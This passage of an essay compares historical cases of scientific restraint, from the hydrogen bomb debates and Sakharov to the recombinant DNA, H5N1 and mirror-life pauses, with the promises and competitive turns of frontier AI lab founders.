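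Fermi and Rabi, who had argued over the 10 per cent ten years earlier, wrote the minority statement. They called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that America invite other countries to join it in a conditional pledge not to build one. They thought America could probably detect a rival's test from a distance, even without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if a rival broke the pledge.

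The committee still supported other weapons. In the same report, it recommended more work on battlefield atomic bombs and studies of how to expand the production of bomb material. Its members therefore sacrificed little by advising as they did, and a sceptic could see their advice as a preference for one weapons programme over another.

Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and America never made the offer Fermi and Rabi had proposed. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and the committee supported it at once. Oppenheimer later testified that if this had been the proposal in 1949, the members "would never have opposed the development". That is hard to reconcile with the statement that nobody should ever produce the bomb. Technical doubts may have mattered more in 1949 than the moral language suggests, or the members may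 have adjusted to a decision they could no longer change.

### Why Bethe refused and then returned

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. When Teller asked him in October 1949 to return full-time to work on the hydrogen bomb, Bethe had serious misgivings and refused. He visited Los Alamos the following April, where he defended the committee's advice and met "almost universal hostility".

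He nevertheless joined the work that summer. Bethe, in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, explains that he hoped to prove the weapon impossible. Such a proof would have protected both countries without requiring either to trust the other. Ulam's calculations, which cast doubt on the original design, encouraged him. (Teller told the FBI that Oppenheimer had sent Bethe to find out whether the bomb would work, which Bethe denied.)

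The new design ended that hope in the spring of 1951. Bethe then cooperated as well as he could and was at Los Alamos in early 1952, when the team had to solve major problems in designing the first test device. He still considered the bomb a calamity, but he worked on it because he thought that once a country is in a race, "one clearly must endeavor to win it", although people can try to prevent the race from starting.

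By that rule, nobody would leave a race that had already begun. The rule also fits poorly with Bethe's own view that losing this race would not have been fatal. Writing in 1954, he imagined that the Soviets had their one-megaton bomb and America had only atomic bombs. Using published figures that he could neither confirm nor deny, he assumed that America could deliver 1,000 atomic bombs of half a megaton each. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the bomb's energy, so each of these would destroy about 63 per cent of the area that the Soviet bomb would. Bethe concluded that America would have been "in quite a good position". Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a rival weapons laboratory, likewise wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the common belief that the committee's advice would have led to disaster was "almost surely wrong".

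Bethe's refusal probably did not delay the hydrogen bomb. In his 1954 *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he did not think there had been any delay, because there was no clear technical plan when Truman made the decision. Los Alamos tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, about three years after the committee's report. Bethe was still a consultant there thirty years later.

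### What dissent cost Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser after losing the argument over the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a security hearing and revoked his clearance, which ended his government work. His advice on the bomb was part of the case against him. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reproduces an exchange in which the commission's lawyer asked whether the majority statement opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program." Bethe thought Oppenheimer had opposed only a crash programme, and cited Oppenheimer's 1949 letter calling it "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon.

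Besides the committee's advice, the case against Oppenheimer included his lie to a security officer about an incident that involved possible spying. The commission based its final decision on his character and associations. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that an unknown person who had done the same would certainly have lost their clearance. In 2022 the US Energy Secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

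Oppenheimer probably did not expect this penalty when he signed the statement in 1949, so it is little evidence that he was sincere then. Scientists who dissented after 1954 knew what they might lose, so their dissent was stronger evidence of sincerity and presumably rarer. Teller also suffered for taking the other side, because many American physicists shunned him for the rest of his life for testifying against Oppenheimer.

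### Sakharov and the view from Moscow

Andrei Sakharov was the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He declined to join the weapons programme in 1946 and again in 1947, but in 1948 "I was no longer given a choice", he wrote in his memoirs, quoted by sakharov.space. He still came to believe in the work because he thought matching America's weapons would prevent a war. He later reflected that he had been "creating an illusory world to justify myself".

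Shortly before he died in 1989, Sakharov wrote that Stalin's government would have continued developing the weapon even if America had held back. It already knew about the weapon's potential, he wrote, and would have interpreted any American halt, temporary or permanent, as a deceptive manoeuvre or as "stupidity or weakness". He therefore thought there were very strong arguments for Teller's position.

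Sakharov was 28 in 1949 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, but the records support him on one important point. Gorelik shows that the Soviet Union stepped up its hydrogen bomb effort in June 1948 and was working on two designs by that autumn, more than a year before Truman's decision. If America had announced that it would not build the bomb, the Soviet work would probably have continued.

American restraint might still have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. Bethe thought that once America announced it would go ahead, the Soviets had no choice but to follow. A month after the first American hydrogen bomb test, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that if anyone passed hydrogen bomb secrets to Moscow, it was the people who insisted on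 testing as early as possible. Gorelik, however, credits Sakharov with finding the successful Soviet design independently.

Sakharov's argument also does little to weaken the case for the minority's proposal. Even if Moscow had dismissed the offer as a trick, America would have lost little by making it, provided Bethe and York were right about how well American atomic bombs would have protected the country in the meantime. The Soviet Union did not test what Bethe regarded as a true hydrogen bomb until late 1955.

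Sakharov's doubts grew while he was still designing weapons. He estimated that radioactive carbon from each megaton of even a "clean" hydrogen bomb would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years. His government published the calculation in 1958, when it supported a Soviet halt to testing, but resumed testing later that year. In 1962 he pleaded unsuccessfully with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to cancel a test that duplicated another. The following year the leadership took up his suggestion to ban atmospheric tests, the most harmful kind, and signed a treaty with America and Britain. This is some evidence that insiders can influence a programme by staying, though the treaty allowed weapons development to continue through underground tests.

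In 1968 Sakharov released an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom, and the authorities removed him from secret work. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and later spent almost seven years in internal exile. *Patriotic Work*, a review of his memoirs in the London Review of Books, describes him as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in weapons for twenty years. That experience made it hard to dismiss his warnings as ignorant.

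### How far the comparison goes

| | Gave up or lost | Was the motive believed? | Did the programme change? | Returned to weapons work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Influence over nuclear policy | Groves distrusted him | No | No |
| Rotblat | A career in nuclear physics | Security officers suspected spying, and colleagues heard a cover story | No | No |
| Bethe | A role in the first months of the hydrogen bomb project | Los Alamos kept inviting him, but Teller was suspicious | No | Yes |
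| Oppenheimer | His security clearance | Officials doubted his loyalty | No | He never left, and backed the new design in 1951 |
| Sakharov | His position, and later his freedom | Widely abroad, but not by his own government | Testing moved underground | No |

Governments owned these programmes, so a physicist who refused to take part withheld only their own work. In 1948, Sakharov could not even refuse. A founder with enough control over a company can order it to stop frontier training, whereas none of the five physicists could order a weapons programme to stop.

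Governments also controlled who heard the objections. Rotblat could not explain himself to his colleagues, Szilard's petition ended up in a file, and the committee's report remained secret until the 1970s. An AI founder can publish a warning within hours, so the physicists' failure to persuade is weak evidence that a founder would fail too. War and the fear of war also made it harder for the physicists to object, because officials could treat an objection as disloyalty.

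In other respects, stopping is harder for a founder. The committee could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known use outside war, whereas a lab that stops building AI also gives up products that people want. The physicists also worked for salaries. Szilard earned $4,000 a year under the government contract that began in November 1940, so few people could think he was building the bomb to get rich. A founder with billions of dollars in shares has a much stronger financial reason to continue.

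## Biologists who halted their own research

Biologists have usually had more control over their work than the physicists who built nuclear weapons. Several times since 1971, biologists have stopped a line of research before any government ordered them to. Some of these halts lasted and others ended within a year, so they are a better guide than the physicists' protests to what sustains restraint.

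### The experiment Paul Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, her teacher, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene. He urged Berg to stop the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Mertz had already decided to drop it. In 1972 she found a much simpler way to join DNA and made molecules that might have let her clone a gene before anyone else, but she sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

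Others soon took the lead. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, used Mertz's method to clone bacterial genes. Later that year they cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, one of Berg's students. Berg learned of it only afterwards and was upset that he had not been first.

These experiments used safer material than a tumour virus. But Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some of the scientists requesting plasmids, the rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier. Berg, whose private decision had stopped the work only in his own laboratory, recalled, "I was really shocked."

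In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues publicly asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

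Nobody could enforce the letter, and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, issued guidelines in July 1976. They required airlocks and protective clothing for the riskiest experiments, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. Congress passed no law, and NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the dangers came to seem small.

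The scientists agreed to end the pause seven months after it began, and the federal rules appeared two years after it began. Complying was fairly easy, because the letter covered only two types of experiment and the scientists planned to meet early the next year to reconsider. Restraint did not ruin Berg's career, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA.

### How a signatory came to found Genentech

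Herbert Boyer's name is third on the 1974 letter. Yi's account shows how soon business followed the warning. On 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared, Cohen described the cloning method to Stanford's patent office. Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Cohen and Boyer in November, during the pause. Berg, who was organising the Asilomar meeting, worried that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Few of the scientists at the meeting knew about the application. Boyer had considered making human insulin in bacteria as early as 1974, and in April 1976 he founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist.

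Boyer kept his word. The letter called for a delay until scientists had assessed the hazards, and the Asilomar meeting had ended the pause 14 months before he founded the company. The letter also allowed the most profitable experiments, which put animal genes such as the one for insulin into bacteria, as long as scientists weighed them carefully first.

His signature is therefore weak evidence of how worried he was. Signing did restrict his own field, since he and Cohen worked with genes for antibiotic resistance. But leading figures in that field were signing, and refusing would have been conspicuous.

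Researchers took the NIH rules less seriously once they were racing to clone insulin. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, who worked for Boyer's UCSF colleague Howard Goodman, cloned rat insulin DNA using a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that NIH had not yet certified. The team discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones, which they later destroyed. A researcher who observed Boyer's laboratory during this period reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

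Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines. They required the most secure type of laboratory for cloning natural human insulin DNA, because it might contain unknown and dangerous sequences. Boyer hired chemists to build the gene artificially, which the guidelines did not cover, and in 1978 the company announced that bacteria had made human insulin. An artificial gene contains no hidden virus, so the guidelines arguably made the work safer even though Genentech avoided them. When the company went public in 1980, Boyer's stake was worth tens of millions of dollars.

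NIH could not enforce its guidelines by withholding grants from companies that received none. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that such companies have nonetheless complied voluntarily. They may have had a commercial reason. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules on recombinant DNA in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry operate there and did not hinder research. A company can accept rules about how it makes its product more easily than a ban on the product.

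### Two pauses in flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread readily between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, so a version that spread between people could be catastrophic. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals. Fouchier said it was a pity that it had come to this, and admitted that the researchers feared the government might otherwise step in, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012).

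The two teams paused after they had done the experiments that caused the controversy, and both published their results during the pause. The organisers wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, so they had largely decided to resume it. US health agencies also promised to observe the pause, which gave it some force because NIH had funded both studies.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended extending the pause until governments had settled the safety conditions. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after extending it from 60 days to just over a year. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (2013), they told scientists in countries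 that had not yet set conditions to keep waiting. This applied to anyone with American funding, wherever they worked.

The next pause came from the funder. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* counts 21 projects that it halted. It lasted a little over three years, about three times as long as the voluntary pause. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each proposal. ("Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.)

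In May 2025, an executive order led NIH to again stop funding dangerous work of this kind, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) made the ban general in July 2026. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research, including privately funded research, would take new legislation. A funder can keep a pause in place longer than the researchers themselves would, but it can also reverse its decision, and it can't stop research it doesn't fund.

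### One violator and the norm against editing babies

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA, appeared in 2012. Biologists call its use on embryos germline editing because the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children. In March 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and 17 others published an appeal in *Science* that strongly discouraged anyone from using it to make babies while its safety and ethics remained unsettled, but did not oppose laboratory research. Two of them, Berg and David Baltimore, had signed the 1974 letter. The scientists had no power to enforce their appeal, but many countries already banned the practice, and that December Congress barred American regulators from considering trials of it.

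In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

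The norm failed to prevent the experiment, and no punishment could reverse the changes to the children's DNA, but the norm did affect what happened next. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and nobody is known to have repeated it. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 does not appear to have carried them out. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the norm, the prison sentence, or the lack of a strong medical reason to repeat the experiment.

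The case also shows how a violation can stay hidden. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, but none raised a public alarm. The world found out largely because he wanted recognition. A violator who wanted secrecy might have gone undetected for years, so there may be more violations than the one we know about.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a norm like this was likely to fail eventually. If 200 groups can do something forbidden, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing it in any given year, the chance that at least one does it within a decade is about 86 per cent. With only five such groups, the chance is about 5 per cent. Nearly every group obeys the norm in both cases. Whether one violation is tolerable depends on the harm it does. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, which was serious, but a single escape of an uncontrollable organism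 could harm everyone.

Commercial interest may put more pressure on the norm than one ambitious scientist did. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### Stopping before mirror life exists

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror cell would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might not recognise it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to limit it.

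Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, used to work towards making mirror cells. *Scientists Got $4 Million to Build a Doomsday Weapon (And Then Stopped)* (Bhat, 2025) reports that she and three other researchers won a $4 million National Science Foundation grant for this work in 2019. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*, Adamala says she was excited by the uses and was perhaps "trying not to think too hard about the possible downsides". She had trained in chemistry and had not appreciated how much natural predators and immune systems control bacteria. She changed her mind gradually as she talked to people who work on biosafety.

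Adamala also says she spoke out, rather than just stopping quietly, because others might still find the idea attractive and pursue it, much as scientists had planned Berg's experiment after he gave it up. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, December 2024) warned against creating mirror organisms. Her warning is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because she gave up one of the first projects of her independent career and still calls it fascinating. But she could keep her laboratory and her wider research on synthetic cells, and she still supports work on mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs. A founder who closed a frontier lab would have much less to fall back on.

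Biologists have heeded the warning so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts think making one would take 10 to 30 years. Two years of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the norm works, since nobody could have broken it in that time even if they had wanted to.

The UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of its parts. Much of the relevant research has other purposes: some biologists make mirror molecules as possible drugs, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. It is hard to decide how far each kind of research should go before the remaining step to a mirror cell becomes too easy.

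Supporters of the warning have therefore turned to funders and governments. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories added in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders work together to restrict money for high-risk mirror biology. The US policy of July 2026 partly did this by including mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding.

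### America gives up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research, whatever the Soviet Union did. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. (Even a president's order did not reach everyone. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA had kept a small supply of shellfish poison.)

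America gave up little by leaving this race. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were much use in battle, and America could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Cheap and effective germ weapons would also have helped poorer countries more than a superpower. In the two-lab game, stopping while the other side races is worth 0. For America in 1969, it was worth nearly as much as both sides stopping, so the government had little reason to race, whatever the Soviet Union did.

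The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that it has no provisions for verification, partly because weapons programmes are so hard to identify, but that no state is documented to have attacked another with biological weapons in the treaty's first 50 years. But the treaty also forbids making the weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

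Andrei Sakharov thought that Stalin's government would have treated an American halt on the hydrogen bomb as a trick. Some evidence suggests that Soviet officials did see the American halt on biological weapons that way. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed America was hiding a programme of its own. He changed his mind after touring American sites in late 1991 and finding none. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence made the halt even less credible to Moscow by using double agents to pass on false reports of continuing weapons work.

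Alibek is only one witness, and the belief suited officials whose budgets depended on an American threat. Soviet leaders also had a reason to expand the programme that was unrelated to American intentions. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, persuaded them that the new genetics could produce better weapons. A more believable American exit might therefore have changed little, though it would have deprived the programme's supporters of one argument.

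### What made restraint last

The table compares conditions that might have helped each halt to last, and adds frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Capable groups | Source of money | Immediate profit | When the halt came | Are violations visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few | Mostly NIH | Low at first | Before the most feared experiments | Probably, on publication |
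| H5N1 | Few | Mostly governments | Low | After the key experiments | Probably, on publication |
| Germline editing | Many | Mixed | Low | Before any births | Only if someone talks |
| Mirror life | None yet | Mostly public funders | None | Probably a decade or more ahead | Untested |
| Biological weapons | Several states | Governments | None | After the weapons existed | The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden for over 15 years |
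| Frontier AI | Few | Investors and customers | Very high | No general halt; powerful models already exist | Releases are, but training may not be |

Five cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. A long halt is also not always a success. The recombinant DNA pause was short partly because it succeeded in giving scientists time to write rules for a danger that turned out to be small.

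Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. A handful of companies lead, and they depend on a few chip suppliers, as early gene cloners depended on a few laboratories for enzymes and plasmids. That makes an agreement easier to negotiate and a violator easier to identify. But each remaining company also has more to gain by continuing than a biologist had from one forbidden experiment.

AI has almost no equivalent to the control that funders had over biologists. NIH could withhold a grant without losing anything, but an investor who withholds money from a leading lab may give up a large return. Chip suppliers have similar power over the labs, but they profit from every training run.

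Low profit is the condition AI most obviously lacks, and Genentech's case suggests that this matters a great deal. Within three years of the 1974 letter, the prospect of selling insulin had given scientists a reason to hurry, overlook the rules or look for work the rules did not cover. America's exit from biological weapons lasted even though its main rival cheated, probably because America had so little to gain by resuming its program.

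Adamala says that nobody has made mirror life, so scientists can still stop it, but that AI is "out of the box already". She also does not want to stop AI, which she uses to write code. The difference in timing is a good argument against expecting a halt to AI in general, but a weaker one against stopping short of a particular ability that no system has yet. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her, suggests that AI researchers could likewise renounce particular lines of work, since AI is not "an inseparable bundle". The biologists made a similar distinction when they opposed mirror organisms but not mirror molecules.

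A ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human help might be the closest equivalent to the biologists' halts. It would have to come soon, since METR already finds it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. It would also be harder to enforce, because an AI company can profit from a forbidden model by using it privately, while biologists usually publish their experiments to get credit for them.

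## Whether the turn to competition can be predicted

If a founder's turn to competition can be predicted, people should discount the next founder's promises from the start. Such a turn means dropping a stated restraint to keep up with rivals, so whether a founder has made one depends on what they had promised. Herbert Boyer signed the biologists' appeal in 1974 and founded Genentech two years later without breaking his word. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence also warned about their technology, and at least four of these companies went on to compete at the frontier.

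### Five founders and their promises

DeepMind promised to limit how its technology would be used, not how fast it would advance. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on terms that ruled out military and intelligence uses. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis also signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. In February 2025, Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026, it signed a Pentagon deal that, by Turner's account, made no binding concession to employees' ethical concerns.

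Hassabis gave his reasons to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that anyone could now use openly available models nearly as good as the best. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always been to weigh benefits against harms. He made the same point in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "We're the same people who we were yesterday." Turner replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself.

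Hassabis made no comparable promise about speed, though he told Perrigo in 2022 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". ChatGPT came out a few weeks later. The following spring he said "This is wartime", according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports his warning that racing makes AI harder to keep safe, which he gave while running one of the leading competitors.

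OpenAI began as a response to Google's acquisition of DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The next month he proposed a foundation that would own the technology and treat safety as "a first-class requirement", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' emails. Under his proposal, researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December and described its research as free from any need to make a financial return.

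OpenAI's later conduct and its explanation for that conduct both concern money. According to a timeline OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk, it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. That summer the founders agreed on a for-profit company, then fought over who would control it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes two of them warning Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI created its commercial arm the next year. OpenAI chose the timeline's evidence as a party to the dispute, but the emails reproduced there show that both sides wanted a for-profit.

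People still disagree about what Anthropic promised after its founding in 2021. Ruben Bloom recalls employees saying that it would not push the frontier. The nearest written statement is in its 2023 *Core views on AI safety*, where Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities work because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That policy covers publishing and doesn't commit the company to staying behind. Within weeks of that statement, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Anthropic explains this with the argument for staying in the race. It much more clearly dropped a restraint in 2026, when it withdrew its written promise to pause.

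Musk's case is odd because he called for a pause in the same month that he registered an AI company. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, though he had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March. He announced the company in July, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause did not seem realistic. xAI released its first chatbot in November, after the six months had passed, and the model was weaker than GPT-4. Musk therefore probably kept to the letter's terms, but he was already preparing to compete when he signed it.

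Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) announced in June 2024 that it would make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and so avoid short-term commercial pressure. It also said it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and one of its three founders had left for Meta. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, either because superintelligence could take a long time or because people should see powerful AI at work before then. SSI had still not released a product, so its restraint had lasted at least 17 months.

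### Forecasts made before the outcome

Within a week of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that sharing advanced AI would give it to careless people as well as careful ones. This was a serious criticism of the announced plan but a weak forecast, because OpenAI later stopped sharing its best models. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (April 2017) was a better forecast. Hoffman thought that founding another AI lab was likely to make the problem worse, and OpenAI did go on to speed up the race. However, he gave no date or probability, and nobody can yet say whether humanity is less safe than it would have been without OpenAI.

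Sutskever made the most accurate early forecast of OpenAI's conduct in January 2016, when he wrote to his co-founders that, as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 and later published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. But outsiders couldn't use this forecast, because OpenAI didn't release the email until 2024.

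The founders' other forecasts were mixed. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that hardware for human-level AI would cost less than $10 billion in total. Anthropic's commitments for a single year are now about seven times that. He also predicted that within three years AI would completely solve robotics and consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by 2020.

Musk told OpenAI in January 2018 that it was certain to fail unless it merged with his car company, Tesla. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that he thought its chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small even with a merger, but that it "just isn't zero." He was right that OpenAI would need a rich partner, but that partner was Microsoft rather than Tesla, and he underestimated OpenAI's odds.

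Altman's forecast that nobody could stop AI is the hardest to evaluate, because he then founded one of the companies that made it come true.

None of this shows much skill at predicting which founders will change course. People remember the critics who turned out to be right, so a fair test would also have to include warnings about founders who kept their word. It would also have to compare the critics' predictions with a simple rule that someone who knew nothing about AI could have applied in 2015, such as that a nonprofit that comes to need billions of dollars will look for investors.

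### Cost, selection and reassessment

That guess rests on the first of three possible causes, the cost of computing power. Sutskever explained the problem to Musk in June 2017. Until recently, a large cluster of chips had let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. New methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment, so the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete became 10 to 100 times larger. A month later, he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 for $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year, and he expected to increase the spending exponentially.

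Donors can cover a budget of $18 million. If that budget tripled every year, it would pass $13 billion in six years, and few people give away that much. The money would then have to come from investors, customers or a large technology company, all of whom want something in return. On this account, even a founder whose values never changed would end up competing.

A second possibility is that the people willing to build such companies were always likely to compete. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. A commenter on the email archive suspects that, without Page, Musk would have found another reason to step in. The commenter writes that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than others. If so, they would probably show little sincere interest in joining someone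 else's project to improve it. Another commenter thinks the outcome was much less certain, and that a clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have changed it.

Selection of this kind would make "drift" misleading, because the founders' aims would have stayed the same while their opportunities grew. Altman's first email to Musk, in which he wanted someone to beat Google, supports this reading. DeepMind was competing too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman as saying, around OpenAI's launch, that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers" to kill the project.

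The third cause is reassessment, in which a founder means the promise but changes course because rivals have advanced. Musk told Sutskever in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", a rule that would lead anyone to abandon restraint early. Both Hassabis's talk of wartime and Anthropic's first release of Claude came after a rival's success.

OpenAI's emails are an unusually full record, but they aren't enough to separate these three causes, because all three were at work within a few weeks. Sutskever sent his estimate of hardware costs on 12 July 2017. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. By early September, according to OpenAI's timeline,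 Musk was insisting on a majority of the shares.

Other evidence could help separate these explanations. If cost is the main cause, founders with plenty of money should keep their promises for longer. SSI fits this so far, but Musk had the money to wait and founded xAI anyway. If reassessment is the main cause, founders should show restraint again when rivals slow down, even if money is still tight. If selection is the main cause, founders should go on competing even with ample funds and slower rivals. The best test of selection would compare founders with equally worried people who had a similar chance to start a lab and declined it. Records from before each founding would also help, especially any that show what the founder planned to do once money ran short or a rival pulled ahead.

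The timing of SSI's first product would also help explain why the company turned to competition. A launch when its money was running out would suggest that the reason was cost, while a launch soon after a rival's breakthrough, with billions still in the bank, would suggest reassessment.

### A race for a £2 prize

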